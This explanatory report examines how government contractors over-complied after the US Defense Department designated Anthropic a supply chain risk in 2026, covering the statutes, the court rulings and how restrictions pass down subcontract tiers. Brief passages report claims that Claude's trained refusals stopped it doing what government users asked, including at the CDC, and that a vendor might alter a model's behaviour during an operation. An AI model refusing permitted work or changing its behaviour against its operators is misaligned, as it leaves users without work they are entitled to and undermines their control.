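# How far contractors cut ties when the government blacklists an AI vendor

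## What is anticipatory over-compliance, and what happened to Anthropic in 2026?

Governments sometimes exclude a supplier from public contracts on security grounds. Government contractors then have to decide how the exclusion affects their own dealings with that supplier, and some cut ties more widely than the law requires. In 2026 the US Defense Department excluded Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, from its contracts on security grounds.

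On Friday, February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no firm doing business with the US military could now conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. A few hours later that night, Kindo, a Los Angeles startup that sells an AI platform to security engineers, stopped writing code with Anthropic's models. Its founder, Ron Williams, said in Upstarts' *A Startup's Guide To The Anthropic Vs. Pentagon Showdown* that he could not risk treating the directive as an empty threat. Some of Kindo's customers sell to the department, and Kindo hopes to sell to the government itself soon. If the dispute dragged on, he might have to remove months of code.

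No rule required any of this. Hegseth signed the formal determination four days later, and the statute he cited to Anthropic covers national security systems, such as those that run weapons or intelligence work. Even the post, read literally, addressed firms that do business with the military, and Kindo's only link to the military was through its customers. Kindo's response may also have been unusual. Upstarts spoke to about a dozen founders and investors, and other startups that expected to work with the department planned to keep using Claude until they received formal guidance or were told to stop.

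A firm over-complies when it responds to a government designation by cutting more ties with the listed party than the law requires. Over-compliance is anticipatory when the firm acts before a binding rule exists, or because it expects a wider rule than the one in force. Kindo did both, since it acted before the determination and guarded against a ban broader than the statute allows.

Over-compliance is hard to count. Firms change AI vendors for ordinary reasons, such as price or quality, so a cancelled contract belongs to the actual reach only if the firm would otherwise have kept it. The result also depends on when the count is made. Suppose a contractor took Claude out of a weapons system on March 1, two days before the rule required it. A count made on March 2 would include both that contractor and Kindo, which no rule ever required to act, but a count made a week later would include only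 Kindo. The actual reach can also fall short of the rule, when forbidden dealings continue during a phase-out or go unnoticed.

Whether a contractor over-complied also depends on the standard used. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) judged that Hegseth's post went "several steps beyond" what a designation would require. A contractor that removed Claude from its human resources office was therefore obeying the post but doing more than the statute required. The statute is the better standard, because a cabinet secretary cannot widen an act of Congress on social media, and a federal judge later held that the post exceeded Hegseth's authority. However, contractors reading the post on a Friday night did not yet have that ruling to guide them.

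### The layers of defense contracting

A prime contractor signs its contract directly with the department. It buys parts, software and labor from subcontractors, who may have subcontractors of their own. Many firms further down never deal with the department, but a restriction it places on a prime contractor can still reach them.

Claude entered this structure at several levels. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic became a direct vendor in July 2025, when it won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. From March 2025 the department also used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, one of those partners, the defense software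 company Palantir, hosts Claude inside secure military networks. Contractors also sold the government products that had Claude built in, or that their engineers had made with its help. The limits of that last kind of use are the hardest to define. Trade associations told the district court that their members faced a compliance crisis and had no clear guidance on what applied when their products already contained work done with Anthropic's tools.

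A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that buying from a particular source endangers government systems, and it lets the government exclude that source from certain contracts. Congress created the Defense Department's version in 2010 because it worried that a globalized information technology industry had left the department's networks open to attack. The law defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. The department's 2012 instructions listed the adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

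The department acted against Anthropic under Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. 3252), the 2010 defense provision, and Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Contractors had no earlier domestic case to help them work out what the designation meant for them, and the familiar precedents were Chinese companies such as Huawei.

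### What the two sides wanted

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the department started discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth instructed that an "any lawful use" provision go into every department contract for AI services, which left little room for an exception.

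The department first argued that the military should decide how to use the tools it buys. Its officials said, in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, that "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weaponry" are full of gray areas, that the military cannot negotiate individual cases with a private company, and that it has its own standards for using a tool once it buys it. After talks broke down, the department added a security argument. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote in a four-page memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation. He also argued that the company's increasingly hostile statements to the press had raised the risk. By oral argument in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new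 red lines," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each restriction. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. His objection to surveillance was mainly legal. He said that AI changes what is possible with data on Americans in ways that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more than its user intended. He denied wanting any part in military decisions, and his *Where things stand with the Department of War* describes the exceptions as concerning "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He had also offered to help the department move to another vendor.

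Much of the disagreement is about what such a clause would do during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, the clause was close to a veto. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. That policy was purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see the department's prompts. Similar limits had been in force for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance.

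Whether the firms that dropped Claude were over-complying depends partly on the reason for the designation. If Claude had a hidden flaw, a bank or software company that dropped it would be making a sensible security decision, not over-complying. In the California case, however, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining objection was to Anthropic as a supplier to the military. A firm with no military work that dropped Claude over the designation was therefore reacting to the government, not to new information about the product.

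### The dispute, date by date

Contractors had at least eleven days' warning before the Hegseth post. On February 16, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that a designation would require companies doing business with the department to certify that they did not use Claude. On February 25, the department asked two major defense contractors to assess their reliance on Claude, which Axios' *Scoop: Pentagon takes first step toward blacklisting Anthropic* (2026) described as a first step toward a designation. A cautious firm could have started to withdraw at either point.

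The following account of the main events after that comes mostly from the district court's order and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

- February 27: President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth publishes his post.
- March 3: Hegseth signs the determinations under Section 3252 and Section 4713.
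- March 4: Anthropic receives formal notice of the designation.
- March 5: The department's chief information officer orders Anthropic's products off all department systems within 180 days.
- March 9: Anthropic sues in the federal district court in San Francisco and petitions the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.
- March 26: Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco grants a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, the Hegseth post and the Section 3252 designation.
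- April 8: The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it hears the case.
- June 3: The department rejects Anthropic's request to reconsider, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026).
- August 27: Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- September 25: The D.C. Circuit upholds the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one.
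- October 13: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.
- November 20: With the request still undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case.

Anthropic could win in San Francisco and lose in Washington because the two courts were judging separate legal actions. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government made this point to the D.C. Circuit in September, arguing that Lin's judgment did not support Anthropic's attempt to reverse the Section 4713 designation.

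The blacklisting's legal force for contractors changed during the year. On February 27 it had none, apart from whatever force the post had. From March 3 it rested on two determinations, one under Section 3252 and one under Section 4713. Lin delayed her injunction by seven days and the government did not ask for an emergency stay, so from early April the Section 3252 designation was blocked while the Section 4713 designation stayed in force. A contractor that dropped Claude on March 1 was acting under different law from one that dropped it in May, even if both gave the same explanation.

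### Three groups of firms

The designation meant different things to different users of Claude, and lumping them together makes over-compliance impossible to measure.

Some firms used Claude in covered defense work, meaning department contracts for the systems that the statutes protect. Palantir, which hosted Claude on military networks, is the clearest example. These firms had to stop using Claude in that work, at least while a valid determination was in force. They could over-comply only by stopping before they had to or by also removing Claude from work that wasn't covered.

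Other defense contractors used Claude elsewhere, in commercial products, in back offices, or on projects for other customers. The post and the statute differ most on these uses. Hegseth's wording covered all of them, but Amodei maintained that a designation "doesn't (and can't)" limit uses unrelated to a firm's specific contracts with the department. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects. A firm can have both covered and uncovered uses, so a company-wide ban complies for some and over-complies for others. Over-compliance should therefore be counted by use of Claude rather than by firm.

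The rest of Anthropic's business customers do no defense work, and neither the statutes nor the literal text of the post applied to them. This group includes Kindo, though it is a borderline case because its customers' contracts gave it something to lose. The group also includes contractors to civilian agencies, which faced separate pressure from Trump's order to those agencies. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. That switch looks like over-compliance if we consider only the Defense Department's designation, but much less so if we also consider Trump's order.

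Upstarts put Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the department at about 1 percent of the company's annual revenue run rate. Anthropic told the district court that the full set of restrictions, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was seeking an injunction, and its figure assumes a ban as broad as the one in Hegseth's post. Even if the figure is heavily discounted, most of the feared loss would come from customers other than the department.

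## What does the law require contractors to stop doing?

Section 3252 and Section 4713 give powers to government officials, but neither lists things that contractors must stop doing. A contractor has to drop Claude when an official uses one of these powers on its contract, for example by ordering the contractor to leave Anthropic out of a subcontract. The legal reach of the designation therefore depends on which contracts the statutes cover and what officials can demand in those contracts.

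### Section 3252

The Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force can use Section 3252 only when buying a covered system or a covered item of supply, according to the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. A covered system is a national security system, such as one for intelligence or for commanding troops. A covered item of supply is information technology bought for inclusion in a covered system that could endanger the system if compromised. A program that picks targets on a classified network is a covered item of supply, but the payroll software of the company that wrote it is not.

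Defense Department regulations, which the district court quoted in its August order, narrow this further. Equipment counts if the department uses it directly, but equipment that a contractor uses counts only if the contract requires it, or requires its use "to a significant extent" in performing a service or furnishing a product. Equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract" doesn't count. If the department orders an intelligence tool built on Claude, the contract requires Claude. If a contractor's engineers decide on their own to write test scripts with Claude, the contractor has a good argument that Claude is incidental. The regulation gives no figure for a significant extent, so cases between these two are open to dispute.

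Within that territory, officials can do three things:

- exclude a supplier that fails qualification standards meant to reduce supply chain risk in covered systems;
- exclude a bidder whose proposal rates too poorly on supply chain risk;
- refuse to let a contractor subcontract with a particular source, or direct a contractor for a covered system not to consider that source for a subcontract.

Only the power over subcontracts affects a contractor's own choice of suppliers, and it applies to subcontracts under the contract in question. The department cannot use it to tell a missile maker which AI model to use in its other businesses. Officials also cannot use the power unless the purchase or contract already contains a specification, evaluation factor or clause about supply chain risk.

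Before ordering an exclusion, the secretary must consult procurement officials and make two written findings: that national security requires the exclusion as a way to lower supply chain risk, and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The secretary must then notify the congressional committees and explain which milder measures the department considered and why they would not work. The secretary can keep the reasons secret after finding in writing that disclosing them would be riskier than withholding them, and companies then cannot challenge the exclusion in a bid protest. The department did not rely on secrecy against Anthropic and filed its whole record on the court's public docket.

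Until December 2024, the secretary needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress then made the procedure easier by replacing this requirement with a duty to consult. The department's own regulations still required the under secretary's assessment, but in Anthropic's case Michael, the department's negotiator, wrote it instead.

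Judge Lin held on August 27 that this violated the regulations. She also found that Hegseth had only asserted that milder measures were unavailable. His six letters to congressional committees were identical and discussed no alternatives. Her main objection was to the use of the statute at all. She read its language about sabotage and subversion as covering covert acts and hacks, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract negotiation.

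The government's best argument for a measure stronger than not buying Claude was that its ordinary procurement powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, whose model might reach the department inside another firm's product. Lin answered that Michael's memo never gave this reason and that existing rules already restrict some subcontracts with excluded firms.

While the Section 3252 designation stood, its effect on contractors was fairly narrow. The government told the court that the designation excluded Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor, from "procurements involving national security systems". Lin added that Section 3252 does not let the secretary make all defense contractors, including those with no covered systems, stop working with a company.

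### Section 4713

Congress passed Section 4713 in December 2018 as part of the *Strengthening and Enhancing Cyber-capabilities by Utilizing Risk Exposure Technology Act* (2018). The head of any executive agency can use it for that agency's purchases, not only those involving national security systems. It applies to "covered articles", which include information technology and cloud services of all types. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* also includes products and services with embedded or incidental information technology, so a contractor cannot rely as safely on the argument that its use of Claude was only incidental.

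The procedure begins with a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer. The agency must then notify the supplier and give it a chance to respond. After that, the agency head must find in writing, much as under Section 3252, that the action is necessary to reduce supply chain risk and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The determination must also specify a class of procurement actions, and the agency can then take any action in that class. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, these actions include barring contracts with the supplier and barring subcontracts that use the supplier "to perform work for the agency", so the power does not cover a contractor's work for other customers, such as an airline.

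In an urgent case, the agency head can act first and notify the supplier afterwards, as Hegseth did. The *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, argued that the department had not followed the required process and was destabilizing government contracting. The supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review a Section 4713 action. Anthropic therefore needed two lawsuits, and Lin could not rule on this determination.

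The two statutes define supply chain risk differently, and the difference decided the litigation. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny, disrupt or manipulate its function. An American company that openly restricts its own product is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system, but much easier to describe as a person manipulating one.

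### How these differ from other blacklists

A FASCSA order comes from a different part of the same 2018 Act. An interagency council recommends it, and the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence can issue it. Contractors must check a government website for these orders and keep the listed products out of their contract work. A Section 4713 determination is one agency's decision about its own purchases, and it does not create that general duty to check. Hegseth chose Section 4713, so a contractor that searched only for FASCSA orders would not have found his decision about Anthropic.

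Debarment makes a company ineligible for new federal contracts across the government, usually after misconduct such as fraud. It normally comes with procedural protections that Section 3252 lacks. Under a rule that Lin cited, other contractors may not sign subcontracts worth more than $45,000 with a debarred firm unless there is a compelling reason, but the rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products. A contractor could therefore subcontract with a debarred software company for an ordinary commercial program. Even debarment would have restricted other contractors less than what Hegseth announced on X.

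A sanctions listing goes much further. When the US Treasury puts a company on its main sanctions list, it freezes the company's American assets and bars Americans from almost all dealings with it. The ban applies even to Americans with no government contracts. The Hegseth post described a similarly broad ban on dealings, but only for firms that do business with the military. Congress has given the president sanctions powers in other laws, which Hegseth did not invoke.

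### The March memo

The department's chief information officer issued a memo in early March to carry out the determinations. The district court dates it March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, dates it March 6. The memo ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most. It also told the department's components to take the products off various lists and marketplaces that the department uses to buy technology.

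The memo's prohibition also applied to all contracts with the defense industrial base, the department's term for the companies that supply it. Officials were to add the prohibition to all current and future contracts, and contractors had to certify their compliance in writing. The memo allowed only narrow exemptions.

The department did not need the statutes to remove Claude from its own networks, because it can stop using a chatbot without finding that the chatbot's maker is a danger to the country. Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose its AI vendor, and she wrote that it could have taken Claude off its national security systems through normal procurement, with Anthropic's help.

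The instructions on contractors are harder to defend. Section 3252 could not support a rule for all defense contracts, because it covers only national security systems and the technology that goes into them. A contract to supply uniforms or maintain barracks involves no covered system. Section 4713 is a better fit, since it covers information technology generally and any subcontract work for the agency. But it still applies only to purchases of covered articles, so a rule for every contract is lawful only if officials apply it only to the parts of each contract that involve those articles. A uniform contract would have few or no such parts.

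Neither statute mentions certification. The department could make a certificate a condition of new contracts, as it can with other lawful terms, but adding one to an existing contract would normally require the contractor's agreement or a clause that already allows the change. A promise not to use Claude in performing the contract would be close to the scope of Section 4713, but a promise not to use Claude anywhere in the company would in effect restore the post's ban. The memo, as the district court quoted it, supports the narrower promise because it refers to contracts rather than to everything a contractor does.

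Lin treated the memo as part of the Section 3252 designation that she set aside, which left Section 4713 as the memo's only possible legal basis. The original 180 days ended at the start of September, between her ruling and the D.C. Circuit's.

### The Hegseth post

Read literally, the post's ban on "any commercial activity" between military contractors and Anthropic covered far more than the use of Claude, including business unrelated to defense. A cloud company that sold email to the Army could not rent servers to Anthropic, and a bank with a branch on a military base could not lend to it.

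The government eventually conceded that no statute supports this ban. In its summary judgment papers, it did not defend the ban and asked the court to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he lacked the power to order it. Lawfare's Roger Parloff, who followed the summary judgment hearing live, reported that the government's lawyer accepted that Hegseth had no authority beyond the procurement actions in the statute.

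The concession let the government argue that the court had nothing to review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, federal courts can generally set aside an agency's action only if it is final, meaning that it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. If the post was only rhetoric and the real decision came on March 3, Anthropic had no ban to challenge.

Lin rejected this for several reasons. The post came from the secretary himself, used unqualified language and declared the decision final. The department never withdrew it. At the March hearing, its lawyers refused to agree to an order blocking the ban and told her the department "will take action as needed". The department also has broad discretion over which companies it hires, so it could enforce the ban by not renewing a contract, without issuing a notice of violation that the contractor could challenge in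 court. Lin added that if an agency's lack of authority made its orders unreviewable, the worst violations would be the hardest to challenge.

She was less certain whether another sentence in the post, in which Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic, was itself a final action. She considered that question a "close call" but did not have to decide it, because the designation was unlawful either way.

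The post exceeded Hegseth's power but was, in Lin's view, a real order while it lasted. She wrote that any company doing business with both Anthropic and the department before her March injunction would have been violating the order. This makes the contractors who obeyed it look more reasonable, but the law still did not require them to obey. The post did create a risk of losing work, which helps to explain why firms over-complied.

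### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Section 4713

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September 25 majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They had to decide whether a vendor that openly limits its product can be a supply chain risk under the 2018 Act.

The majority's answer depended on how it read two verbs in the statute. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive or secrecy. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

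According to the majority, Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. It has blocked the model from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of principles it wants the model to follow. The majority wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred Claude's use in a military operation overseas. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the record connected the episode with the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

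The same incidents look less serious in the California record. The refusals the government cited there occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the military operation.

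Anthropic's strongest factual point was that it has no back door or "kill switch" to interfere with a model the department is already using. The majority accepted this but focused on future models, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the department cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. Lin had found the same risk manageable, since the department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before deployment and the department decides when to deploy it. The majority gave more weight to the secretary's judgment because the question involved national security.

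The statute also required Hegseth to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The majority held that he could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. This passage matters most to contractors because it means the department does not have to sort harmful uses from harmless ones before excluding Anthropic from its work. But the passage concerns contractors' uses that could affect the department, and it does not support a ban on their civilian business.

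The majority also rejected Anthropic's other claims. It found that any mistake in delaying the notice was harmless, because the department sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth considered and rejected the response in June. On free speech, it found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the motive for the actions before her. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under Section 3252, but that section's narrower definition did not control the case under the 2018 Act.

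Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from its neighbors in the list, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and that together the verbs describe intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, the legislative history also showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". She wrote that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

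Both readings have some support in the text, but Congress's wording choices favor the majority. It wrote "any person" in 2018, although it had used "an adversary" in 2010, and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. Henderson has the better argument about consequences. She warned that the vendor that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Other AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so almost any of them could qualify as a supply chain risk under the majority's definition. The remaining protection is the two required findings, necessity and the lack of a milder alternative, and the majority was willing to accept a clean break as satisfying the second.

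### What remains in force

As of early December 2026, the Section 4713 determination is in force, but the Section 3252 designation and the ban in the Hegseth post are not. Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit is pending. If the court grants it, the September judgment will ordinarily be vacated, but the determination will stay in force unless the judges also suspend it, which they refused to do in April.

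Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) says the surviving restriction covers the military's use of Claude and defense contractors' use of it "for Pentagon work". That summary is fair, and much narrower than the post. The difficult cases are those in which a contractor uses Claude to produce something for the department but does not deliver Claude itself.

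Code is the clearest example. Suppose a contractor's engineers draft part of a logistics program with Claude, check it and deliver it to the Air Force. The department doesn't receive a copy of Claude, and the contract never asked for one. The contractor can argue that it bought a general office tool rather than subcontracting work for the agency. The department can reply that Claude performed some of the work, that the March memo covers all defense contracts, and that a model could put a flaw into code as easily as a person could. The contractor's argument is stronger if it holds a general license for the whole company than if it bought Claude specifically for the Air Force job. Neither court decided the point, and the way a restriction passes through subcontracts complicates it further.

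The table applies these rules to an imaginary prime contractor that makes weapons and civil aircraft and also runs a cloud platform. It assumes the department has written the restriction into the firm's defense contracts and granted no exemption. The literal wording of the Hegseth post would have forbidden all five uses.

| Use of Claude | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a weapons system | Forbidden | This is technology for the department's own systems, which Section 4713 covers. It was also the core case under Section 3252 before Lin's ruling. |
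| Drafting code for a defense deliverable | Disputed | The work is for the department, but Claude is not part of the product and the contract may not call for it. |
| In the civil aircraft division | Permitted | The division does no work for the department. Only the post covered this use. |
| In human resources | Permitted | Claude is a general business tool here, and no defense contract requires it. |
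| Resold on the cloud platform to civilian customers | Permitted | The customers are not the department or firms buying for its contracts. Selling Claude to the department on the same platform is forbidden. |

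## How does an exclusion travel from prime contractors to subcontractors?

When the Defense Department puts a restriction in a prime contractor's contract, the prime repeats it in purchase orders to its subcontractors, and they may repeat it to their own suppliers. Any of these firms can reword the restriction before passing it on, so it can become broader without any official deciding to broaden it.

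The standard contract clauses explain little of how the Anthropic exclusion reached subcontractors. The clause that implements Section 3252 does not require primes to pass anything down. Primes must put a different clause into every subcontract, but it concerns FASCSA orders, and the department used Section 4713 instead of issuing such an order. Subcontractors therefore had to learn what to do about Claude mainly from the demands of contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage government contracts, and from letters and forms that primes wrote themselves.

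### What the standard clauses require

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the common rulebook for federal purchasing, and the Defense Department adds its own supplement, the DFARS. Two DFARS texts implement Section 3252. DFARS 252.239-7017 notifies bidders that the department may use its Section 3252 powers and look into their supply chains. The matching contract clause, *252.239-7018 Supply Chain Risk* (2022), requires a contractor to "mitigate supply chain risk" in what it supplies to the government. The clause sets no deadline and does not require the contractor to report or certify anything.

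Contracting officers must use both texts when they buy information technology that is a covered system, is part of one, or supports one. The department, now called the Department of War, kept that limit when it reissued its instructions in July 2026 in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026).

The Department of Defense's interim rule of November 2013 originally put the clause into all information technology contracts and required contractors to pass it down to subcontractors. One commenter objected that the government could then remove a supplier at any tier, and that losing a remote supplier could disrupt every firm above it. The final rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2015), removed the flow-down requirement and limited the clause to covered systems. The department also promised that each exclusion would concern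 a particular source selection and would not be a "blanket exclusion", and it expected to use the power very infrequently.

The department can still exclude a subcontractor by telling the prime not to hire it. The law firm Covington noted in *DoD Issues Final Rule Addressing Exclusion of Contractors* (Inside Government Contracts, 2015) that the final rule encouraged contracting officers to consider requiring government consent for all subcontracts. An official who uses this route has to name a source and a contract, so the exclusion is clearly defined. But Covington warned that repeated exclusions could add up to a blanket one.

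The clause that enforces FASCSA orders, *52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), goes into every federal contract. According to the National Law Review, it has no exception for tiny purchases, small businesses or off-the-shelf products. The prime contractor must include the substance of the clause in every subcontract, including commercial ones.

The prime must repeat its website check for new orders at least every three months, but it does not pass this duty down to subcontractors. If it finds a prohibited product in its contract work, or a subcontractor at any tier tells it of one, it must report the product to the government within three business days. It then has ten more business days to explain what it did to prevent the problem and what it will do in future.

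The government is now replacing this clause as part of a wider rewrite of the FAR. The new clause, 52.240-91, which appears in the Department of Energy's *Part 40* (2026), combines FASCSA orders with older bans on products such as Kaspersky software and TikTok. It also shortens the deadline for the first report to 72 hours, so a contractor that finds a prohibited product on a Friday afternoon would have to report it by Monday instead of Wednesday. In June the FAR Council, which writes the common rules, proposed making the rewrite a formal regulation, and the July instructions told defense contracting officers to use the revised text. Contracts signed before the change can still contain the old clause.

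| Clause | Where it belongs | Must the prime pass it down? | First report due | Did it carry the Anthropic exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.239-7018 | Information technology contracts for covered systems | No, not since 2015 | None | Only the Section 3252 designation, while that stood |
| FAR 52.204-30 | All federal contracts | Yes, except the quarterly check | 3 business days | No, because there was no FASCSA order |
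| FAR 52.240-91 | Contracts under the revised FAR | Yes, with similar exceptions | 72 hours | No, for the same reason |

Even a FASCSA order would not have applied to a subcontractor's business outside its federal work. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) told clients in early March that such an order would not stop a contractor from using Claude for purposes unrelated to its federal work. The new clause makes the same distinction. It lists certain prohibitions that apply "regardless of connection to contract", including a ban on using some Chinese telecommunications equipment, but FASCSA orders are not on that list.

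Specialists sometimes confused the clauses. In their April brief to the D.C. Circuit, the Industry Trade Associations that supported Anthropic treated 52.204-30 as the clause that implements a Section 4713 determination. But the clause's definition of a FASCSA order refers to the separate exclusion and removal orders under the 2018 Act. A prime contractor that followed the associations' reading would think it had to pass the Anthropic exclusion down to all its subcontractors.

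### One exclusion, three tiers down

ACT (2026), an association of small software firms, gave the D.C. Circuit several scenarios based on talks with its members. In one, a mid-tier supplier to a prime defense contractor uses another company's online tool to manage its projects. That company's engineers recently used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to rebuild the tool's interface. The supplier doesn't know this, and its contract gives it no right to find out.

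Suppose the department now adds its ban to the prime's contract. The invented wording in this table shows how a narrow ban could reach the software company.

| Document | Who writes it | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Contract change | Contracting officer | Do not use Anthropic products in performing this contract |
| Supplier letter | Prime | Comply with the ban on Anthropic products |
| Questionnaire | Prime | Does your company use any Anthropic product? |
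| Certificate | Mid-tier supplier, for its vendors to sign | We do not use Anthropic products and did not build our software with them |

The wording of an exclusion can vary before it reaches a prime contractor. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) reported in July that different agencies, and even different offices of one agency, were sending contractors materially different certifications. A prime with ten defense contracts might receive several definitions of using Claude. The easiest response is to send the broadest one to every supplier.

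General Atomics, which makes military drones, sent its suppliers a real letter of this kind in April, *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), about the chief information officer's memo. The company told them that the restriction "applies to all Defense Industrial Base (DIB) contracts", and that they should review the memo and all orders from General Atomics and take appropriate measures "as needed". It also said it might ask them to confirm their compliance.

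The General Atomics sentence about all defense industrial base contracts follows the memo and does not widen the ban. The phrase "as needed" also allows a supplier to conclude that it has nothing to do. But the chief information officer had addressed the memo to Pentagon leaders, military commanders and agency directors, so a machine shop or a small software company had to decide for itself what an internal instruction to officials meant for its own work.

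The largest change in the example comes in the questionnaire, where the prime asked about the whole company, although the contracting officer had asked only about the performance of one contract. The prime may have done this only for convenience, because a yes-or-no answer about a company is easier to process than an account of how each order uses software. However, a supplier that uses Claude only to write advertisements must now answer yes and then either explain that use or stop it.

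The supplier then widens the ban again by asking its vendors how they built their products. The company behind the project management tool sells to all kinds of customers and does no work for the department in any ordinary sense. It may not know which lines of its code came from Claude, and ACT told the court that no tool exists to find out. It can refuse to sign the statement, sign it without knowing whether it is true, or drop Claude Code and promise not to use it again. If it drops Claude Code, the ban has ended a use of Claude two contracts below the one the contracting officer changed.

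Standard terms can also widen a restriction, even when nobody has Claude in mind. Crowley (2024), a shipping and logistics group, tells suppliers to its government services business to read "Buyer" for "Government" in the clauses it passes down. That makes sense for clauses on inspection or delivery. If a prime applied the same substitution to DFARS 252.239-7018, its suppliers would owe the prime a duty to mitigate supply chain risk. Read literally, the clause would also let the prime use the powers in Section 3252. A private company cannot acquire a cabinet secretary's powers that way, but it could well enforce the duty to mitigate.

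A subcontractor that drops Claude because of such a term is meeting its contract with its customer. The over-compliance came from whoever higher up the chain changed "this contract" to "your company". A study that counted only the firms that stopped using Claude would therefore count the lost uses correctly but could attribute them to the wrong firms.

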